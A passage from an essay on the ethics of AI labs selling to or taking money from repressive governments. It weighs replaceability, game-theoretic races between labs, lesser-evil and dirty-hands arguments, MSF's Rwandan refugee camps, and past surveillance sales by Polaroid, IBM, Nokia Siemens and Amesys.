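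Lepora and Goodin offer the formula as a rule of thumb for making decisions, but it can still support rough comparisons. The difference between 0.72 for the stake and 0.4 for the chatbot isn't meaningful, since doubling the chatbot's tiny contribution would reverse it. The gap between the chatbot and the security system is much more reliable. Even if every factor for the security system were halved and every factor for the chatbot doubled, the security system would still score higher, by 4.5 to 3.2. The security system's lead over the permit system is less certain. If the security system's factors were halved and the permit system's stayed the same, the permit system would score higher, by 5.4 to 4.5.

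Multiplication creates a worse problem than imprecision, because a very small contribution makes even a terrible wrong look trivial, as it does for the minority stake. If a hundred companies each provided one percent of what a state needed to jail its critics, each would score less than 1, even though together they had enabled the state to jail them all. The same problem led Kutz to write about Dresden.

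## Does it matter that a rival would make the deal instead?

A lab that helps a government do wrong may still be at fault even if a competitor would have signed the contract instead. The lab might admit that the deal would help the government do wrong, but argue that refusing would protect nobody. In the formula for weighing a deal, the lab would be claiming that replaceability, r, is close to 1.

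### George the chemist

In *A critique of utilitarianism*, Williams (1973) imagined George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older man points out that if George refuses, the research will continue and the job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably push the work along faster.

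George's refusal would therefore cost his family an income and probably speed up the weapons work. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce, seems bound to tell him to take the job. Williams doubted that answer, and he objected even more to the reasoning behind it. Under utilitarianism, George is as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself, and his opposition to the weapons is one more preference to add to the sum. Williams thought someone who gave up his deepest convictions whenever the sum required it would lose his integrity.

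Utilitarians can try to defend a refusal by pointing to its remote effects, such as sparing George guilt or setting an example. Williams was unconvinced. If taking the job is right, George's guilt is a mistake, and a utilitarian has little reason to give it much weight. The example matters only if other people notice and follow it.

A lab has a weaker excuse than George. If he refuses the job, his children face hardship, while Anthropic in 2026 faced, at worst, a somewhat lower share price. George can also take the job and work slowly, but a lab that does poor work for a ministry will lose the contract to a keener rival. Enforcing a usage policy is the closest a lab can come to George's lack of zeal.

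### Small harms and waiting rivals

Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, wrote that most people don't take excuses like "someone else will do it" very seriously. But he thought anyone who believes moral decisions should depend on consequences would find them very hard to reject. He also distinguished "someone else will do it" from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

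Glover answers the second claim with an example in which a hundred bandits raid a village at lunchtime and each takes one villager's lunch. The following week they feel uneasy about this, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover concludes that when a hundred such acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it.

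Derek Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim and turn a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end the pain is severe. Then each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, though no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. On this view, a small share is no excuse for the hundred suppliers that each give a repressive state one percent of what it needs.

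A rival who is only waiting to sell is a harder case. For Parfit, the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. If two labs each sell a security service a tracking system, and either system would have been enough to make the arrests, the two labs are that group. But if one lab sells and the other is only ready to, the seller could not have prevented the arrests by refusing, and the other lab has not done anything yet. Under Parfit's principle, neither lab is clearly to blame, even though one of them supplied the system.

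Critics of consequentialism conclude that what people do matters independently of what would have happened otherwise. For the same reason, Kutz holds people accountable for participating even when their participation makes no difference. For example, a hired killer can't excuse a murder by saying that someone else would have taken the job.

Consequentialists can reply that the rival is never quite certain to step in, so a refusal always has some chance of preventing the harm. They can also count the refusal's effect on other people, which Glover took seriously. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course at Pomona College, explains that Glover thought only consequences matter in these cases. On his view, then, the excuse that a rival would make the deal instead works only if it is true.

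### What a refused state can download

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models on servers they control and sell access to them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the developer of an open-weight model releases the trained weights for anyone to download and run. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek have produced many of the leading open-weight models. A government that an American lab has turned away can download one of these models instead.

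Open models used to be poor substitutes. In a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta's open Llama 2 had a composite score of 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models now trail the best closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index of AI progress, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. That lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears.

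Other estimates are somewhat longer. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen.

How much a few months matter depends on the abuse. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as those open models can handle, but that either kind is good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Sorting a blogger's posts or drafting propaganda takes much less time than that, so r for the model itself is close to 1 for such work.

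A lag matters more when the target is also using AI to defend itself. If a security service wants to break into phones whose makers use the newest AI to find and fix flaws, a model that is always four months behind may keep failing. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as stuck in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Its article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed labs may pull further ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

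Moonshot also can't see what a ministry does with its own downloaded copy of a model, or cut off its access. This makes the open model resemble George's keener rival, because if a lab refuses to sell, the ministry may switch from a supplier that monitors its use to one that can't. But that is a reason to sell only if the lab really would cut the ministry off.

Authoritarian powers can already download a model about three months behind Anthropic's best, so Anthropic can at most keep democracies some months ahead. This weakens the replacement argument for building AI at all. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building it deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Chinese labs may also be so close partly because they learn from American models, as Anthropic alleges. If so, American labs have helped create the substitutes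 that now make their own refusals look pointless.

### Engineers, support and computing power

A government that has a model's weights still needs chips and engineers to run a surveillance system with it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a single copy would fill the memory of about ten of the largest AI chips, and a ministry with thousands of users would need many copies. The ministry would also need engineers to connect the model to its cameras, phone records and identity databases, and to repair the system when it fails.

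The values of r below are invented for a state with some technical staff and few chips of its own.

| What the state needs | Where it could turn after a refusal | r |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A free download | 0.95 |
| Engineers and support | Local firms, Chinese suppliers, another American lab | 0.6 |
| Computing power | Existing data centres, smuggled or Chinese chips, another American lab | 0.4 |

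If the state needs all three, r for the whole system can't be higher than 0.4, because the model is useless without chips. If the system would do 50 units of harm, refusing prevents at least 30 units on average. A lab that looked only at the free download would put the figure at 2.5.

Abu Dhabi, by contrast, could replace most of what a lab might withhold, because it already has G42's engineers and is getting a very large data centre. But it could do so partly because American companies agreed to supply it. Each data centre they build in an authoritarian state raises r for every later deal, so a supplier that justifies a deal by saying the customer could replace it anyway can help make that true.

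Another American lab could replace the whole package at once. Amodei has said that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and xAI's plans in Saudi Arabia show that at least one of them is willing to make such a deal. But large sales to the Gulf also require American export licences for the chips, so Washington has considerable control over whether a rival can step in.

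A lab's own choice can also change r. Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices spread because rivals have to compete with them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice won them over, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

If he is right, refusing a government's money could be one of those practices, and Anthropic cannot treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed. Amodei can't easily hold both that Anthropic's example moves the whole industry and that Anthropic is "stuck with" whatever the industry does. In the earlier example, a deal with a gain of 20 and a cost of 15 passed because r was 0.8. If the lab's refusal made a rival less likely to step in, lowering r to 0.6, the cost would rise to 25 and the lab should refuse.

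### Two labs and one customer

The race to the bottom that the memo describes can be modeled as a game in which two labs each decide whether to sell to a repressive government without knowing the other's choice. In each cell, Lab A's payoff comes first.

| | Lab B refuses | Lab B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A refuses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A sells** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B refuses, Lab A gets 4 by selling and 3 by refusing. If Lab B sells, Lab A gets 1 by selling and 0 by refusing. Lab A therefore does better by selling whatever Lab B does, and so does Lab B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both labs sell and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both refused.

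A binding rule changes the payoffs. If the government imposes a fine of 2 units on any lab that sells, selling alone brings 2 instead of 4, and selling alongside the rival brings −1 instead of 1. Refusing is then better whether or not the rival sells. Any fine above 1 has this effect, as long as the labs expect the government to collect it.

Repeated play can work without a law. Suppose each lab refuses until the other sells and then sells in every later round. A lab that breaks ranks gets 4 once and 1 in each round after that, while a lab that keeps refusing gets 3 every time. Let w be the weight a lab gives to each round compared with the one before. Refusing is at least as good when

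3/(1 − w) ≥ 4 + w/(1 − w)

which means that w must be at least 1/3. If one enormous contract raises the prize for selling alone from 4 to 10, w must be at least 7/9. Labs that expect self-improving AI to settle the race within a year or two will give later rounds little weight, so this kind of restraint is likely to fail when the stakes are highest.

In this game, a promise by Lab A to refuse only as long as Lab B does can help, if Lab B believes it. Lab B then has to choose between 3 for refusing and 1 for selling. A public promise to refuse no matter what does not help, because Lab B would sell alone and collect 4.

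In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving proposes something similar for AI development. A lab would stop work on more capable models, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume if its rivals didn't follow. He admits that the lab would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies rarely do. A lab might have the same trouble with Gulf deals, since a rival could describe a police contract as a cloud-computing agreement.

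The game also leaves out the people the government persecutes. Suppose each lab cares about them and subtracts 2 from its payoff if its sale makes the abuse possible, but nothing if the other lab would have sold anyway.

| | Lab B refuses | Lab B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A refuses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Lab A sells** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each lab does best by copying the other, so both will refuse if they expect refusal. But if each expects the other to sell, two conscientious labs can end up helping to jail dissidents, and each can truthfully say that its own refusal would have changed nothing. Even an unconditional promise by one lab to refuse prevents this if the other trusts it, because the other will then prefer to refuse too. The promise wouldn't restrain a third lab that doesn't care about the victims.

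In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, rejects the idea that the good side should race to build powerful AI before the bad side does. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. In both games, this means refusing, so a lab with an unscrupulous rival gets 0.

Buterin was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who wants the most safety-minded companies to keep their lead. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said he would prefer a pause that everyone agreed to, including governments, or failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He and Buterin disagree about what to do if both attempts fail. Buterin's worry is more pressing for labs than Alexander allows, because nearly every lab believes it is better than the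 next one, and if that belief is enough to justify a deal, none of those labs will ever have to refuse one.

### Is the call for a ban sincere?

The game supports part of Amodei's claim that a company can seek a ban on a practice and still engage in it. A lab that prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1 has good reason to want a ban on selling and to sell until there is one. But a call for a ban is poor evidence of what a lab wants, because a lab that would happily be the only seller, for a payoff of 4, could make the same call knowing that the ban would never pass.

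A lab would give better evidence by making a proposal that is detailed enough for legislators to adopt and that would require the lab to give something up. It would keep supporting the proposal when passage looked likely, and would do on its own whatever part it reasonably could.

Amodei's position on slowing AI development meets much of this standard. In November 2026 he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him demanding that "all frontier AI companies" admit such evaluators. The law would also let the government block dangerous models and make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier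 Essay*, reports that Amodei also opposes letting compliance with the law protect companies from lawsuits.

Anthropic has begun to do some of this alone. Lotz reports that it will try a 14-day waiting period, and that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that the training delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and that the waiting period could delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it. These effects are small, but Anthropic's sincerity should be judged by how much it gives up, and six weeks could be a lot to give up when its rivals are only a few months behind.

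Sceptics point to what Anthropic has not given up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that holds everyone back can benefit the leader. In an accompanying post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, complains that the labs kept releasing stronger models after endorsing a slower pace. Amodei could answer that stopping alone would be like accepting 0 in the game. That answer is a weaker defence of the share sale, since Anthropic was not short of cash.

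His case is much weaker on Gulf money. None of his five principles for legislation concerns who may invest in a lab, and the three bills Mowshowitz lists among his requests are about chips. A comparable proposal would bar every American frontier lab from taking money from funds controlled by authoritarian governments. Anthropic could do without that money now, while OpenAI would suffer most because of its heavy losses. Support for such a rule would have been more convincing in July 2025, when Anthropic expected to need the money.

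Anthropic could still publicly promise to raise no more money from authoritarian governments as long as OpenAI, Google and xAI do the same. It couldn't stop a Gulf fund from buying its shares on the stock market, but it gets no money from those trades. If the other labs ignored the offer, Anthropic could go on as before. It would therefore lose almost nothing by making the offer, and a lab that wants the race to end has little reason not to.

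## Can a good mission justify complicity?

A lab might admit that a deal makes it complicit in a government's wrongs and still believe it should sign. It would then rely on a lesser-evil justification, the claim that someone may do what is normally wrong to prevent something much worse. For example, a hiker caught in a blizzard with a freezing child may break into a stranger's cabin.

### Four conditions

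The hiker's excuse depends on four conditions:

- The harm averted is much greater than the harm done.
- The act is necessary, because the greater harm will probably happen without it.
- The act is effective, because the greater harm probably won't happen with it.
- No less harmful means would work.

The first condition requires a gain "much greater" than the cost, while the earlier formula for weighing a deal accepts any gain that exceeds the cost. The example deal that passed the formula had a gain of 20 and a cost of 15. There is no agreed ratio for "much greater", but if the gain must be five times the cost, a gain of 20 can justify a cost of only 4. Without the discount for harm that a rival would have assisted anyway, the deal's cost is 55 and it fails even the earlier formula.

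The ratio should be high because the people who bear the harm, such as a jailed Emirati dissident, never agreed to it, though they might benefit along with everyone else if a lab prevented a catastrophe.

Necessity depends on the lab's finances, and here OpenAI has a better claim than Anthropic.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. The hiker can be nearly sure that shelter will save the child, but a lab has to believe both that the money will keep it at the frontier and that its presence there will prevent a disaster. Suppose the money raises the lab's chance of staying at the frontier by two percentage points, and staying lowers the risk of human extinction by one point. The deal then has a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing extinction, far below the "probably" that the condition requires.

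The fourth condition requires a lab to try other investors and slower growth first. It also counts against security contracts. A minority stake is among the least harmful ties a lab can have with an authoritarian state, so a lab that can raise enough money by selling shares can't also use its mission to justify a police contract. One police contract is also unlikely to determine whether a lab survives.

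Qatar's first investment in Anthropic, in September 2025, comes closest to passing all four tests, but it probably fails the last one because other investors could have supplied enough money.

### Dirty hands

Walzer (1973) argues in *Political Action* that the right act can still leave a person guilty. By that argument, a lab could be guilty even if its deal meets all four conditions and most people would say it did the right thing.

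In one of Walzer's cases, a good candidate can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. In the other, a newly elected leader who believes that torture is always wrong orders the torture of a captured rebel, who probably knows the location of bombs that will go off in apartment buildings within 24 hours. Walzer thinks both men may be right to act, but that the leader has committed "a moral crime" and ought to know it.

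A utilitarian would reply that nobody can be guilty of doing what was best, though feeling guilty may still be useful because it discourages people from breaking good rules too readily. Walzer answers that people stop feeling this guilt once they accept the explanation, because they no longer believe they did anything wrong. He also points out that people who break a moral rule for good reasons usually offer excuses, and an excuse admits a fault.

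A lab that makes a justified deal still has to answer for it if Walzer is right, but owes nobody anything further if the utilitarian is right.

Walzer compares three accounts of what that involves. Machiavelli's prince does terrible things for the state and wins glory if he succeeds. The sociologist Max Weber's politician suffers inwardly for the rest of his life. Walzer distrusts this figure because "he himself fixes the price he pays". Amodei's remark that he was "not thrilled" about enriching dictators has the same weakness, since it carried no penalty. In Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, revolutionaries kill for their cause and then accept execution. Walzer finds this account the most attractive because it makes people think about what penalty would fit the crime, though he admits that there is usually nobody to impose it.

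A company can admit a wrong and make amends for it, even though it cannot feel guilt. Anthropic could state publicly that it took money from a government that imprisons people for their opinions, name some of the prisoners, and let someone outside the company decide what it owes. Walzer mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that a person who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations. If MGX paid about $7 billion for its shares, as estimated earlier, one percent would be $70 million, enough to pay for many lawyers and secure phones for Emirati dissidents. MGX would presumably dislike these steps, so whether Anthropic took them would also show whether it is as independent of its investor as it says.

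Walzer's argument fits a company less well than a politician. Politicians claim to act in the public's name, and in a democracy voters can remove them. Nobody elected Anthropic or OpenAI to act on humanity's behalf. A deal that fails the four conditions is also wrong even if the company admits guilt.

Even a good justification for complicity can stop applying when circumstances change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* notes that Walzer applied the idea of dirty hands to a "supreme emergency" in his 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars*. His main example was Britain's bombing of German cities. He thought it defensible while Britain stood nearly alone against Hitler, but not after that danger had passed, when most of the bombs fell. A lab that takes a dictator's money in an emergency should likewise stop once it no longer needs the money.

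### Agreements that no mission can justify

The philosopher Avishai Margalit (2009) generally favours compromise, especially for the sake of peace, but he argues in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* that no good result can justify a "rotten" one. A rotten compromise establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation, and it "must be avoided, come what may" (quoted in Commonweal). According to The Key Reporter, his reason is that such an agreement attacks the shared humanity on which morality rests.

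An agreement can be rotten because of its terms or because of who signs it. As an example of rotten terms, a review quoted on the publisher's page at De Gruyter Brill cites provisions of the United States Constitution, presumably those that protected slavery. According to Foreword Reviews' *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, Margalit condemns the Munich Agreement of 1938 because Hitler was a party to it, regardless of what Britain's prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, conceded.

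Few governments are that bad. According to Commonweal, Margalit finds compromise with Stalin easier to accept than compromise with Hitler, because Stalin's regime, though terribly cruel, did not deny that people share a common humanity, while Hitler's placed some human beings outside morality altogether. A government can forbid elections and jail its critics without being nearly as bad as either. Some people would still call the UAE inhuman because of how it treats the foreign workers who make up most of its population.

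Many deals aren't compromises in Margalit's sense. A Dutch review, *Avishai Margalit, On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, explains that he focuses on cooperation based on mutual promises and leaves aside much ordinary bargaining and exchange. A student's chatbot subscription is ordinary exchange, and MGX's purchase of shares probably is too. OpenAI's five-year agreement with Inception42 looks more like a set of mutual promises, but promoting chatbots in schools and offices does not by itself maintain an inhuman regime.

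Some AI deals could meet the description. One is a deal to supply a system that selects members of an ethnic minority for detention, which is rotten whoever the buyer is. Another is a deal to supply a system that lets a cruel ruler do without people who might disobey. Dictators have often fallen when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, so a lab that replaced those soldiers with obedient machines might keep a regime in power for decades. A deal for a large data centre is harder to judge, because the buyer could use it to help run hospitals or to run either of these systems.

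Margalit's limit therefore permits nearly every deal the labs have made in the Gulf. It rules out only the worst agreements, and the deals it permits must still meet the four conditions.

### The Rwandan refugee camps

The closest parallel to the labs' situation is that of aid agencies that, by helping refugees, also helped the organisers of a genocide. Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the killing of 800,000 to one million people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. When a Tutsi-led rebel army defeated them, the extremists fled to Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and Tanzania, taking hundreds of thousands of Hutu civilians with them. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026) uses internal documents and interviews to reconstruct how Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity made up of largely independent national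 sections, argued over what to do.

At first the need was overwhelming. MSF-CRASH's *Humanitarian aid, genocide and mass killings* (2024) puts the death toll in the Zairean province of North Kivu at almost 50,000 within a month of the refugees' arrival, as cholera spread through the camps. Between 25 and 30 people in every 10,000 died each day.

The men who had run the Rwandan genocide also ran the refugee camps. They drew up the food distribution lists and inflated the numbers. At Benaco, in Tanzania, the official count was at least 120,000 too high. MSF-CRASH calculates that, at half a kilo per person, this produced 60 surplus tonnes of food a day, which the leaders could sell or give to their militias. They also taxed the wages that aid agencies paid to refugees, and had people killed for wanting to go home. According to Crimes of War, one former minister, later arrested over the genocide,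 worked as a social services coordinator for the Catholic charity Caritas.

By November the medical emergency had passed. A doctor with MSF's Belgian section put the death rate at 1.1 per 10,000 a day. The Moscow Times' *Charity Quits Camps* reported that between 2 and 4 percent of the refugees in Tanzania were malnourished, compared with about 7 percent of local people.

The French section voted on October 28, 1994, to leave all the camps, and had left by the end of the year. Its managers argued that MSF's presence made the killers look legitimate and strengthened their hold on the refugees. They saw the stolen food as a secondary problem, so better distribution would not have changed their minds. They also denied that a charity must help wherever there is need. One manager wrote that refugees "are not just bellies", and that the camps denied them the freedom to choose.

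The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed, partly because many doctors thought it wrong to abandon patients. Wouter Kok, who ran the Dutch programme in Tanzania, argued that a medical charity should not act as a court and punish people by withholding food. Others wanted to keep the first-hand knowledge that made MSF's public criticism credible. The Belgians tried what they called "humanitarian resistance", which included cutting wages, pressing for an honest census and refusing to treat men they could identify as soldiers. They also warned that if MSF left, charities with less interest in protecting refugees would take its place.

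That warning was partly right. A British charity, Christian Outreach, took over the French section's work at one Tanzanian camp, after the Dutch section had offered to do so. The French departure also did not bring the international police force that MSF wanted. In early November, fifteen agencies had jointly threatened to leave, and the UN secretary-general proposed sending troops, but by January only one country was willing to take part.

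The sections that stayed achieved little more. The census and food distribution improved, but the leaders kept control. MSF's *Deadlock in the Rwandan Refugee Crisis* (July 1995) called the improvements "cosmetic". The Belgian and Dutch boards voted to leave that August, except from a few camps where health was still poor. A senior Belgian manager thought this was too late and that all the sections should have left together.

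Armed men from the camps went on to raid Rwanda and attack Tutsis in Zaire, according to a short history on Zinio. In October 1996 Rwanda sent troops into Zaire alongside local rebels, beginning the First Congo War. These forces broke up the camps, and many refugees died as they fled.

These events support the French section's fear that aid was helping to prepare another war. They don't prove that the section's departure helped anyone, since other agencies kept feeding the camps. The four conditions are a clearer guide. During the cholera epidemic, treatment saved thousands of people, and doctors could reach them only by working in camps that killers controlled. By November, much less depended on MSF's presence, while the militias were still growing stronger.

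The MSF sections that stayed had tried to decide in advance what would make them leave. The Dutch section's list included aid doing more harm than good by supporting a militarised system. In May 1995 the French section asked why the others remained when their own criteria had not been met, and the Belgians replied that they would redefine their objectives. Françoise Bouchet-Saulnier, the French section's legal adviser, saw the same thing happen with a report on the camps. Staff began it to explain why MSF was leaving, but it became a reason to stay because they needed to be there to keep it up to date.

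A lab can drift in the same way. It may take money first to survive, then to grow, and later because it needs to be large to influence the law. Labs have a weaker case than MSF did in one respect, because doctors could count the patients they saved, while a lab can only estimate its effect on a disaster that may never happen. But selling shares to MGX contributes far less to any abuse than handing out food through the organisers of a genocide.

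### If the stakes are unlimited

One objection to the lesser-evil argument is that it can justify anything if the mission is to save humanity. In the earlier example, the deal had a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing extinction. With about eight billion people alive, that chance is worth an average of 1.6 million lives. Even if the lab requires the benefit to be five times the harm, it could accept a deal that killed 320,000 people. If it also counts future generations, there is almost no limit to the harm it could accept.

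A defender of the lab can reply that high stakes satisfy only the first condition. The act must also be effective, and an act with a 1 in 5,000 chance of working is not. People do sensibly act on small chances, as when they wear a seat belt, but a seat belt harms nobody else, and accident statistics show that it works. The lab is guessing at both of its figures, and its act would harm other people.

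Another reply is that the lab might raise the risk of extinction by speeding up the race. Suppose it thinks its presence has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by one point and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit of the deal then falls by four-fifths, to 320,000 lives. At five to one, that benefit would still excuse 64,000 deaths.

Doubt alone therefore doesn't solve the problem. A lab needs a limit that stays fixed however high the stakes are, such as a minimum chance of success or a list of deals it will never make. Margalit's rule is one such limit. Any fixed limit might one day forbid the deal that would have saved everyone. But a lab is much more likely to mistakenly believe it faces such a choice than to actually face one, especially when it would profit greatly from the deal.

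### When the judge profits from the answer

Walzer saw the same danger in politics, where people cannot serve the public without also gaining power and glory. His candidate wonders whether the party boss's offer tempts him for the campaign's sake or his own. Founders and employees of AI labs have even more reason to ask themselves this, because many own shares that gain value as the lab grows, and they also decide whether the lab needs the money.

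This does not make their argument false. A surgeon who recommends an operation may be right, even though she will be paid for it. Anthropic has also turned down money from Chinese-owned customers and from the Pentagon, so its leaders do not always conclude that the profitable choice is the right one. But people who don't stand to profit should also judge the argument, just as a patient facing a dangerous operation would want a second opinion from a surgeon who wasn't going to perform it.

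Taking away the shares would help only up to a point, because people can become attached to their organisation's importance as well as to its money. Nobody at MSF stood to make a fortune from the camps, but the French section's board complained in September 1994 that some 80 charities were "fighting to defend their territory". The Belgian coordinator in Goma accused the French of demanding that everyone leave because they had failed to get a camp there themselves.

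Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could give a second opinion, since its members have no financial stake in the company. But they have a duty to its mission and may be inclined to think the mission requires Anthropic to stay at the frontier. A better reviewer would have no stake in the lab's survival and would hear from people the investing government has harmed. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States is independent of the labs, but it looks for threats to national security and doesn't consider whether an investing government jails its critics.

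## What came of selling tools of control to repressive states?

Repressive governments bought foreign technology to watch and sort their people long before they could buy AI. A few of those sales later became public in enough detail to trace what the supplier knew, what the government did with the product, and what happened to the victims and the supplier.

### Polaroid and South Africa's passbooks

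Under apartheid, black South Africans over sixteen had to carry a passbook recording where they could live and work, and police could arrest anyone who failed to produce one. Polaroid's ID-2 system could take and print an identity photograph in about a minute. The company's South African distributor, Frank & Hirsch, sold cameras and film to the government, which used some of them to make passbooks.

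In 1970 Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, two black employees at Polaroid's headquarters in Massachusetts, found a sample South African identity badge at work. They organised protests and called for a boycott. Polaroid first denied that its products were used for passbooks, then conceded that some film was. It sent four employees to South Africa to investigate. The company announced in January 1971 that it would stay in the country, stop selling to the government and press Frank & Hirsch to pay black workers better, and it also fired Hunter.

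In November 1977 the Boston Globe reported that Polaroid's distributor, Frank & Hirsch, had broken the ban by supplying government customers and had hidden the sales by billing them through a Johannesburg pharmacy. Polaroid cut off the distributor and left South Africa.

Between 1916 and 1984, South African authorities arrested or prosecuted people under the pass laws more than 17 million times. Polaroid's contribution was small, because the laws were decades older than its cameras and another company's camera would have worked, though more slowly. No court penalised Polaroid, and the market it gave up accounted for a tiny share of its sales.

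### IBM in South Africa and Germany

IBM's South African subsidiary supplied computers to government departments from the 1950s onward. IBM machines held the population register for white, Coloured and Indian South Africans, while the British company ICL supplied the computers that ran the passbook system for black people.

From the 1970s the South African government declared several black "homelands" independent and treated millions of black people as citizens of those territories, whether or not they had ever lived there. About eight million people had lost their South African citizenship by the early 1980s. Victims later sued IBM in New York. *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (Berzon and Christen, 2023), a ruling in a different case, recounts their allegation that IBM provided computers, training and software designed specifically to produce the identity documents.

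IBM almost certainly knew that the register classified people by race, since that was its purpose. In 1978 the US government banned exports to South Africa's police and armed forces, but IBM could still supply civilian departments, including those that administered apartheid. IBM sold its South African subsidiary in 1987, and the new owners kept selling IBM products.

IBM had faced a similar accusation over its German subsidiary, Dehomag, which leased punch-card machines to the Nazi government for censuses and other administration. In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black argued that managers in New York knowingly helped to organise the persecution of Jews. Historians accept that Nazi agencies used the machines but dispute how much punch cards helped officials locate individual Jews, because officials also had local registers and lists that they forced Jewish communities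 to compile. Historians also dispute how much the managers in New York knew and controlled once the war had begun.

### Nokia Siemens Networks in Iran

Nokia Siemens Networks, a Finnish-German joint venture, supplied Iran's main telephone company in 2008 with a monitoring centre that let the authorities listen to calls. Such equipment is common because most countries, including those in the EU, require phone networks to let police intercept calls with legal authorisation. In Iran, however, no independent court controlled whose calls the security services could intercept.

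Nokia Siemens knew enough about the risk to sell its monitoring-centre business in March 2009. Three months later, huge crowds protested against the official result of Iran's presidential election, and the authorities arrested thousands of people. Isa Saharkhiz, a journalist jailed that July, sued the company in Virginia, alleging that officials had found him through his mobile phone. He dropped the suit within months. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the equipment could also inspect internet traffic, but the company denied it. Little public evidence connects this monitoring centre to particular arrests.

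In June 2010 a Nokia Siemens executive told a European Parliament committee that the company should have understood the situation in Iran better. By then the main cost had fallen on Nokia's handset business. Shopkeepers in Tehran had reported that customers were boycotting its phones. The monitoring business continued under its new owner as Trovicor. In 2011 Bloomberg reported that interrogators in Bahrain had confronted an activist with transcripts of text messages, and that Trovicor had maintained the interception system there.

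### Amesys in Libya

In 2007 the French company Amesys agreed to sell Muammar Gaddafi's government a system for intercepting and analysing communications. Its Eagle software could sort through email and other internet traffic and show who was talking to whom.

Amesys had plenty of reason to be cautious. According to French press reports, its Libyan contact was Abdullah al-Senussi, Gaddafi's intelligence chief. A Paris court had convicted him in his absence in 1999 over the bombing of a French airliner that killed 170 people. The company later said it had supplied the system to fight terrorism and crime. France was rebuilding relations with Gaddafi at the time, so Amesys could believe its own government approved.

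Reporters who entered an abandoned surveillance centre in Tripoli during the 2011 uprising found Amesys manuals and files of intercepted messages. TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* describes dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services that emerged in 2016 and reportedly showed extensive use of the technology to track, arrest and torture opponents. Afriques en Lutte's *Libye -Affaire Amesys* relays the accounts of five Libyans who traced their arrests to their emails and described mock executions, electric shocks and beatings.

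Amesys's parent company sold the Eagle business in 2012. French journalists later reported that a firm run by former Amesys managers had sold Egypt a successor to Eagle.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

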